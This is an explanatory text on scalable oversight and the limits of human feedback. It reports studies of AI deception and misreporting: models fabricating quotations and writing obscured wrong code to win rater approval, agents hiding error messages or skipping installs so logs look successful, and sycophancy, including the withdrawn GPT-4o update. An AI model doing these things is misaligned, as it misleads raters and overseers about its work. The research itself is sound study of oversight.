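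The amount of computation required may be a serious obstacle. The theorem's bound on the estimator's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each split. For 20 claims, this is about $10^{18}$, so the prover must split arguments into only a few claims at a time. That takes more rounds, and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ with each round. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels of splitting, the payoff is 1/4,096 of the largest final reward. The estimator's errors must be even smaller than this payoff, and the bound on its work grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. A trained estimator might need much less work than the bound allows.

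The result is a proof about idealised players, and an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since replaced with the probability of each claim taken separately. The proof also assumes that the human judge decides the final, simple claims correctly, so the method gives raters smaller questions but doesn't protect against wrong answers to them.

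## What is feedback worth when the model knows more than the rater?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose splitting an argument into small claims, but the rater may still not know enough to judge each one.

### The label records how plausible an answer looks

Suppose a user has tested positive for a disease that 1% of people have. The test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The user asks how likely they are to have the disease. One answer is about 8%, and another is 90%.

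The first answer is right. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. But 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so only 9 of the 108 positive results are genuine.

A rater who knows this calculation will choose 8%, but one who doesn't will probably find 8% absurd for a test that detects 90% of cases and choose the other answer. That rater has preferred a convincing wrong answer to an unfamiliar correct one. This can happen even when the rater reads both answers carefully, because the label records only which answer looked more plausible to them.

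Raters can use general knowledge to rule out many false answers. For example, a rater with no medical training can reject advice to drink bleach. But when the truth is surprising, most raters may make the same mistake. If 80% of them prefer the wrong answer of 90%, a Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward $\log 4$, or about 1.39, higher than the right answer's. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 16. A model that gave the right answer 90% of the time before training would give it only 36% of the time afterward, even if it could still do the calculation.

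### Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help people supervise models on tasks they can't judge unaided. Many of the proposed methods share the idea that evaluating an answer should be easier than generating it, which Leike (2024) describes in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI.

Factors are easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. If a model produced the factors of RSA-2048, an ordinary computer could check them almost instantly, and the rater wouldn't need to know how the model had found them.

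A formal proof has the same advantage of coming with evidence that a simple procedure can test. The prover writes it in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows fixed logical rules.

Most answers come with no such evidence. The success of a 30-year plan for a city's flood defences, for example, depends on future rainfall, where people build, and whether later councils pay for maintenance. A reviewer can show the plan is bad by finding one serious flaw, but to show it is good they would have to rule out flaws nobody has thought of. Noticing that the plan omits something important may take more understanding of the subject than writing it did.

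Specialist judgements are hard to check because checking them takes the same knowledge as making them. For example, a lawyer asked whether a court would admit a certain statement as evidence may answer only "yes", and a rater would need to know the law to check that answer. An explanation helps only if the rater can tell whether its legal reasoning is sound.

Leike argues that evaluation is also easier than generation in AI alignment research, and he hopes to use this to train an AI researcher. The experiments he describes involved coding, school mathematics and similar tasks, so they don't test that claim directly.

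### Why labels can't separate knowledge from imitation

Training a model to report what it knows is difficult, so a rater who knows less than the model can't rely on asking it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can see the vault only through a camera, so a thief could take the diamond and fool them by putting a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI system can predict the effects of its actions well enough to have information about where the diamond is. Its developers want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using answers from people who have watched the recordings.

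The system could learn at least two policies for answering. One puts the system's information about the diamond into words. The other predicts what a person watching the recording would believe and gives that as the answer.

| Event | Rater's label | Policy that reports what it knows | Policy that reports what the rater would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | There | There | There |
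| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | There | Gone | There |

Both policies match the labels for the first two events, so no number of such labels can separate them. Only the second policy, which reports what the rater would believe, matches the label for the third event. Training on events like this therefore favours the second policy. If the developers remove every such event, the labels favour neither policy.

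The developers could hire investigators who find the picture and change the third label to "gone". The policy that imitates an ordinary viewer would then get that label wrong. But a policy that imitates the investigators would match all the labels, and would differ from the honest policy only when a trick fools the investigators too. Better raters therefore reduce the number of cases in which the honest and imitating policies disagree, but they don't show which of the two training has produced.

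The argument doesn't prove that training will produce the imitator. The honest policy might be easier to learn because the information is already in the model, or imitation might be easier because the model was trained on a great deal of human writing. The labels can't determine which policy training produces, so developers need some other reason to expect honest answers.

### Sandwiching non-experts between a model and experts

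An experimenter can measure how well people supervise a model that knows more than they do only if someone else knows the right answers. Sandwiching experiments therefore use tasks on which experts do better than the model and the model does better than non-experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, and the experimenter checks their answers against the experts'.

In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable language model before answering questions. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about stories too long for participants to read in full in the time they had. Participants did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues called this set-up a trivial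 baseline and considered the result an encouraging sign.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts to find out where the gain came from. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. We might expect the opposite if participants had exposed the model's errors by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer, and that this may explain some of the gain.

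The transcripts don't prove this, because people probably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations could coincide with wrong answers even if every message helped. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. Deference also can't fully explain the gain on QuALITY. Participants who hadn't read the story would know few answers themselves, and accepting the model's answers would only match its score, so some participants probably caught its errors.

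### How deference can pass for supervision

Suppose a rater knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model answers 75 correctly. If the model's errors are spread evenly, it gets 10 of the rater's 40 questions wrong and 15 of the other 60. The rater corrects the 10 errors and accepts the rest of the model's answers. Together they score 85%, compared with 75% for the model alone and the 70% that the rater would average alone by guessing between two options on the unknown questions.

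The rater catches none of the errors in the 60 questions where help was needed, even though this looks like successful supervision of a stronger system. The table shows what happens with better models and harder questions.

| Questions the rater knows | Model's accuracy | Combined accuracy | Errors caught per 100 questions | Errors accepted per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 85% | 10 | 15 |
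| 10% | 75% | 77.5% | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 40% | 95% | 97% | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 95% | 95.5% | 0.5 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the combined accuracy is high almost entirely because of the model. The figures are also too high if, as is likely, models make more mistakes on questions that raters find hard. If all 25 errors in the first row fell among the 60 questions the rater didn't know, the combined accuracy would be 75%, the same as without the rater.

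Deference is even less useful for training, because on the 60 unknown questions the labels only repeat the model's answers. Training on those labels would reinforce 45 correct answers and 15 wrong ones.

### When research makes raters more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two new experiments. In a preliminary one, 192 people could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before answering difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who used it were right only 69% of the time. Another group, who also saw AI-written arguments for both options, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

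The main experiment gave participants more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who spent several weeks working through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that its answers were usually but not always right.

For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research to check its answer.

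Participants who received the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only improvements of about eight percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small benefit. But neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without research. At 20 minutes a question, the research would have taken about 1,700 hours in total.

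Experts later examined the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants couldn't easily tell which suggestions were helpful, because that also takes knowledge of the subject.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat useful. Their written explanations suggest that many counted it as support when they found no evidence against the answer. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

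Searching for errors and finding none is a legitimate reason for more confidence, although Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. For example, a rater might be 75% confident in an answer before a search that would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the rater should become 81% confident.

This reasoning doesn't justify the rise in participants' average confidence in wrong answers, though. With the same numbers, 30% of searches on wrong answers would reduce confidence to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 57%. More generally, research should on average lower confidence in wrong answers if people weigh what they find correctly. Participants therefore gave too much weight to weak support or to the absence of objections, unless they had started out trusting GPT-4 too little.

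The experiment used a 2023 model, non-expert raters and a very simple form of help. Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general, and that the bias may be weaker among experts. They recommend comparing any new method with simply showing raters the model's answer. If a method does no better than this baseline, its results may come from raters deferring to the model.

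### How far have models passed their raters?

Models now write answers that even experts find difficult to judge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model had produced most of the work. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

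The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and corrected 14 others, though the faulty papers had looked good enough to publish. A single sign error led to the three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

Other papers may be correct but look wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

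Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. She doesn't say which result it was, so we can't tell from her account whether GPT-5.6 Sol was right. These reactions were mostly to how the papers read, and none mentioned a specific mathematical error. If used as preference labels, they would have counted against the papers whether or not the theorems were true.

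Leech and colleagues in October and Infobae in late November both reported that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without formal versions. Infobae gives no count of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed.

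Experts may start using a result before anyone understands why it is true. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work. He added that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

### What a formal proof leaves for people to judge

A formal proof can replace a rater's opinion about whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't show that an accompanying explanation in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative when $x \ge -1$.

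An AI model was asked to translate a false proof into Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial equals 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and wrote a valid Lean proof. A rater who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have approved the false argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time, and it published a paper and a Lean proof. The paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and reaches its weaker bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According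 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

People also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which can be easy even when the proof is long. One of the October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a trick.

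The check was harder for a result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. Five outside physicists accepted the proof in November after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

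Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved only a weak form of existence. The official problem statement accepts this form only if the prover also establishes further properties. The dispute is about whether the Lean code proves what OpenAI said it proves, not whether the code is valid, and non-experts are poorly placed to decide who is right.

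### Could experts judge the answers if they had enough time?

One reply is that teams of experts can still judge most of what models write, so the limit is cost. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study struggled with questions whose answers specialists had already verified. Scientific American reports that experts spent days reading a nearly 250-page OpenAI paper in August 2026 and found that two of its most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper citation. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) calls the correctness of research proofs "hard to establish without expert review", which implies that expert review can often establish it.

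However, checking results can take longer than producing them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results. If an expert needed 40 hours to review each manuscript carefully, which is only a guess, reviewing all 722 would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work.

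Suitable experts are also scarce. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

RLHF needs judgements on a much larger scale. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, and spending 40 hours on each would take one expert more than 700 years of full-time work. But few training prompts need that much attention. If 1% did, seven experts could judge them in about a year, which a large company could easily afford.

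The company would first have to identify that 1%. Raters can't reliably do this if they don't realise they lack the necessary knowledge. Experts could review a random sample to estimate how often ordinary raters are wrong, but this wouldn't correct the labels outside the sample.

Experts can also be wrong even when they have enough time, though their record in mathematics is good. The start-up Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Experts can also take years to settle a question. Harald Helfgott announced a proof about sums of three primes in 2013, and a formal check confirmed it only in November 2026.

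Formal checking is becoming faster. Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and the company said in November that it could now do this in 30 hours. In mathematics, such tools may reduce the effort of checking faster than models increase the amount to check.

Some answers are already too long for any team to review by reading. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. One person reading a line a minute would need about 157 years of full-time work to finish it. A large team could divide the lines, but no member would see how all the parts fit together, so the team could miss errors spread across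 the proof.

Mathematicians accept the proof because several independent Lean checkers have verified it, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains. No similar program can check a flood-defence plan, a diagnosis or a legal strategy. A panel of experts can judge some of these reliably, and there the limit is cost. For others, experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did, or the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. A larger budget would pay for more opinions about the flood defences, but the developer would still have to train the model before anyone knew whether the defences worked.

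## Does training for approval teach models to mislead raters?

In 2017, a simulated robot hand fooled its raters by placing itself between the viewer and the object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mention this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* as an early case of evaluators misreading what they saw.

We can explain this without assuming an intention to deceive. Some of the hand's early movements happened to look like a grasp, people preferred them, and training made them more common. A real grasp would have earned the same approval, but it was presumably harder to learn.

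The same process can affect written answers. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 10% of plainly wrong ones and 80% of subtly wrong ones. If the reward is the approval rate and $\beta$ is 0.25, the best policy changes as follows on two questions, one the model can often answer correctly and one it never answers correctly.

| Question | Right | Plainly wrong | Subtly wrong | Raters approve |
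|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often answered, before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 65% |
| Often answered, after training | 88% | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Never answered, before training | 0% | 75% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Never answered, after training | 0% | 15% | 85% | 69% |

Training works well on the question that the model can often answer, though most of the remaining errors are subtle. On the other question, the model produces no right answers for training to favour, so training replaces obvious errors with subtle ones, and approval more than doubles even though every answer is still wrong.

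This is a form of over-optimisation that is harder to notice than most. When a policy exploits a quirk of the reward model, a person reading its answers can often see that something has gone wrong. Here, the person overlooks the same faults that the reward model fails to penalise.

### Timed evaluators, before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead raters under fairly ordinary training. Evaluators judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known right answers. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

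One task used QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiments. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and two possible answers. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

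The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The model was DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were ten students with Python experience. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on judgements people had made of similar arguments without a time limit. The other came from a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming they lacked enough human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on about two simple tests.

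| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness did not meaningfully improve in any of the three cases. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, so a developer relying on the evaluators would have concluded that the model had clearly improved when it had become slightly worse.

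The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The scoring may explain part of it, because it treated "unsure" as a rejection, which was a mistake whenever the answer was right. But that rule can't inflate the last column, because it counted unsure evaluators as having caught the wrong answer.

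Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and evaluators accepted wrong answers from them much less often than from the models trained for approval. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this reward did not improve the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Anyone choosing between the two kinds of model by human approval would probably have picked the less accurate one.

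### How the wrong answers changed

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but the made-up evidence was more convincing after training. On a question about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, the original model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including figures in billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

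Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, an argument usually defended the same option throughout, and its mistakes were more often subtle errors about cause and effect.

The programs changed in a similar way. One problem was to decide whether a list of ones and minus ones could be rearranged so that a given stretch added up to zero. The original model and the trained model both wrote incorrect programs. The original model's program made the decision in a short function called `check`, where an evaluator could see the error. The trained model's program, which used only nested loops and conditions, was more convincing. It passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original.

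Among the incorrect programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They were also less likely to contain the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic fell back on simple tests, which training had rewarded the model for passing.

Wen and colleagues then used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to try to identify wrong programs. A similar probe had scored 99.3% (guessing scores 50%) on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF model, their probe did little better than guessing. One possible explanation is that the sleeper agent's activity differs when the trigger makes it write flawed code, whereas the RLHF model has no trigger and just produces the kind of program that training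 favoured. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the probe may have failed for a more mundane reason.

### How much the experiment proves

Both models were small even for 2024, and a stronger model could mislead raters either more or less than these did. It would solve more of the problems, so there would be fewer where only a convincing wrong answer could earn approval. But it would also argue better for the wrong answers it still gave.

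The programming result is partly built into the reward, because training rewarded the model for writing programs that pass two simple tests. Wen and colleagues defend the choice by showing that this reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as evaluators correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). That makes it a fair imitation of a hurried rater, but the training used no human labels. The Chatbot Arena version is closer to normal practice, and it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by 23.5 points.

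An evaluator with three minutes could only search a 5,000-token passage for support, because most people need around a quarter of an hour to read one. More time would surely have exposed some of the invented quotations. How realistic the time limit is depends on the employer. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had even less time, while McAleese and colleagues' contractors took far more.

Evaluators also judged one answer at a time as right or wrong, whereas raters in standard RLHF compare two. A fabricated argument may be easier to reject when the rater sees it next to an honest one. Only ten programmers evaluated the programming task, and the increase in their individual error rates was barely significant ($p = 0.049$). The increase was much clearer on the reading questions ($p = 0.003$ for both rewards).

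The basic finding still seems sound. In three set-ups, approval rose without correctness rising too, and this happened far less when models were rewarded for correctness itself. We can't tell from the experiment how large the effect is in a current commercial model, whose developers mix human preferences with verifiable rewards and may give their raters much more time.

### When the rater sees only the log

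Wen and colleagues' evaluators could have found the errors with more time or skill. Lang and colleagues study raters who judge perfectly well but can't see everything that happened. In their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of its work.

In one example, the agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. If an installation fails and the log shows no error, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid the failure or never tried to install anything. A trusting rater prefers this log to one that shows an error, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

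Another example shows both failures that the theory predicts. An agent has to install NumPy, a Python library. The normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds and an error when it fails. The agent can also request a long log that confirms success but that the rater finds tedious, or skip the installation, which leaves the log empty.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that installation works 90% of the time. A success is worth 4, or 3 with the long log, a failure is worth −2, and skipping installation is worth 0. When the rater sees a silent log, they believe with some fixed probability that NumPy is installed, and otherwise that the agent skipped it.

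| Agent's choice | True average value | Value to a rater with 50% trust | Value to a rater with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the normal log | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Install with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The suspicious rater rewards the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

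The trusting rater rewards skipping because they take an empty log as a sign of success. This is deceptive inflation, in which the agent's work looks better than it is. The term refers to the rater's false belief, whether or not the agent intended to create it.

In this example, no level of trust makes the right choice look best. Skipping produces the same silent log as a successful normal installation, without the 10% risk of an error message. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Ordinary RLHF taught the agent to skip the installation when trust was 90% and to write the long log when trust was 10%.

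Their main theorem generalises the example. It assumes unlimited labels and a log that depends only on what happened. If the policy that looks best to raters isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to them, then training must select a policy that shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best policy. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, because that method learns from the same comparisons.

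The raters in this theory never learn from experience. A real rater who found NumPy missing a few times would stop trusting silent logs, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would value it correctly on average. Raters can learn this way only if somebody eventually discovers the truth, which is a reason to collect feedback after the outcome is known, or has been simulated, as in *RLHS* (2025).

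Developers could instead build the rater's limited view into the training formula. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen badly. It found the best choice in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method needs an accurate account of what raters believe when they see each log, which nobody has for real raters. Even with one, developers may still be unable to learn from the labels how much raters would object to an agent hiding errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent tried to hide them.

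### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

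The checks before release mostly missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. The company later called this the wrong decision.

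User testing was a weak safeguard here because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial. The testers who objected instead judged the model by how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

The episode shows that approval can mislead a large company about its own product. It's weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the new reward.

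Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when users rate answers to their own questions. A user whose question contains a false belief may hold that belief, and will then tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. An independent rater often won't share the belief. They haven't tested this conjecture, but thumbs-up data is collected from users rating answers to their own questions.

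### Does sycophancy come from human feedback?

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF creates sycophancy or only strengthens it. Some studies found sycophancy in base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others found almost none until later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies measured different behaviours.

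The researchers tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly at successive stages of training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In a separate test, the user objected after the model had answered.

Counting changed answers can be misleading, because a user's claim changes an answer only if it outweighs the model's existing preference. Suppose a base model favours the right option by 1 in log-odds and a user's claim moves it by 1.5 towards a wrong one, so the model changes its answer. After further training, the model might favour the right option by 4 while the same claim moves it by 3. The model now keeps its answer, though the claim has twice as much influence. Yao and colleagues therefore measured a claim's influence separately from the strength of the original preference.

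Every base model tested already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources and made the models firmer in their answers. Training for human approval can't be the origin of this behaviour, since base models haven't had any.

The results were different when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, but every model with later training gave in more often than its base model. The released versions dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. They gave in even more often when the user named another answer.

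The models already had this habit of giving in after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then made it less common in the Tülu 3 models and more common in the OLMo 2 models. So preference training isn't necessary for this kind of sycophancy and can reduce it.

These results fit Shapira and colleagues' account better than they might seem to, because in that account training increases agreement only where the reward favours it. Public reward models favoured correction on most of the factual questions tested. Even so, one model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

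Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, took a single letter as the answer, and allowed only one objection. Models that reason at length before replying might behave differently. The study also does not isolate what in the example answers teaches a model to give in.

A model can also mislead raters without agreeing with them. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model argued for whichever option it had chosen, and the evaluators had expressed no view beforehand. Its arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed about the same. This looks more like indifference to truth than sycophancy. The reward is enough to explain it, because a correct answer gets no more reward than an incorrect one when raters can't tell them apart.

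### What a persuasion study implies for raters

Evidence from outside RLHF suggests that raters would struggle against persuasive answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

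The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

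Speed and volume seem to explain much of the advantage. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. A rater who rewards answers for being informative could easily make the same mistake. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a person who heard 37 claims would have about 23 seconds to check each one,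 even if they did nothing else.

The study doesn't show that RLHF makes models persuasive or misleading, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade and didn't compare versions before and after training. The participants also weren't raters. Nobody asked them to look for errors or paid them for finding any, and a political opinion has no reference answer to check it against. A trained rater with a search engine and a fixed list of questions should do better. However, Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts, and the evaluators still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about the passages.

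The AI systems' persuasive effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This fading does little to keep persuasion out of a reward model's training data, because raters record their labels within minutes of reading an answer.

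## Can AI critics and other help make raters reliable?

A rater who struggles to check an answer can ask an AI system for help. The rater still gives the label, but first reads a critique, search results or a debate between two models. This help can expose faults the rater would have missed, but it can also persuade the rater of something false, causing a mistake the rater would not have made alone.

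### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique programs. Contractors who can't find the bugs in a program also can't tell which critique of it is best, so McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant the bugs themselves.

Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, added subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In the file-path example, a contractor might replace a safe `commonpath` check with `startswith` and explain that `/safedir_private` would now pass. OpenAI also asked contractors to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

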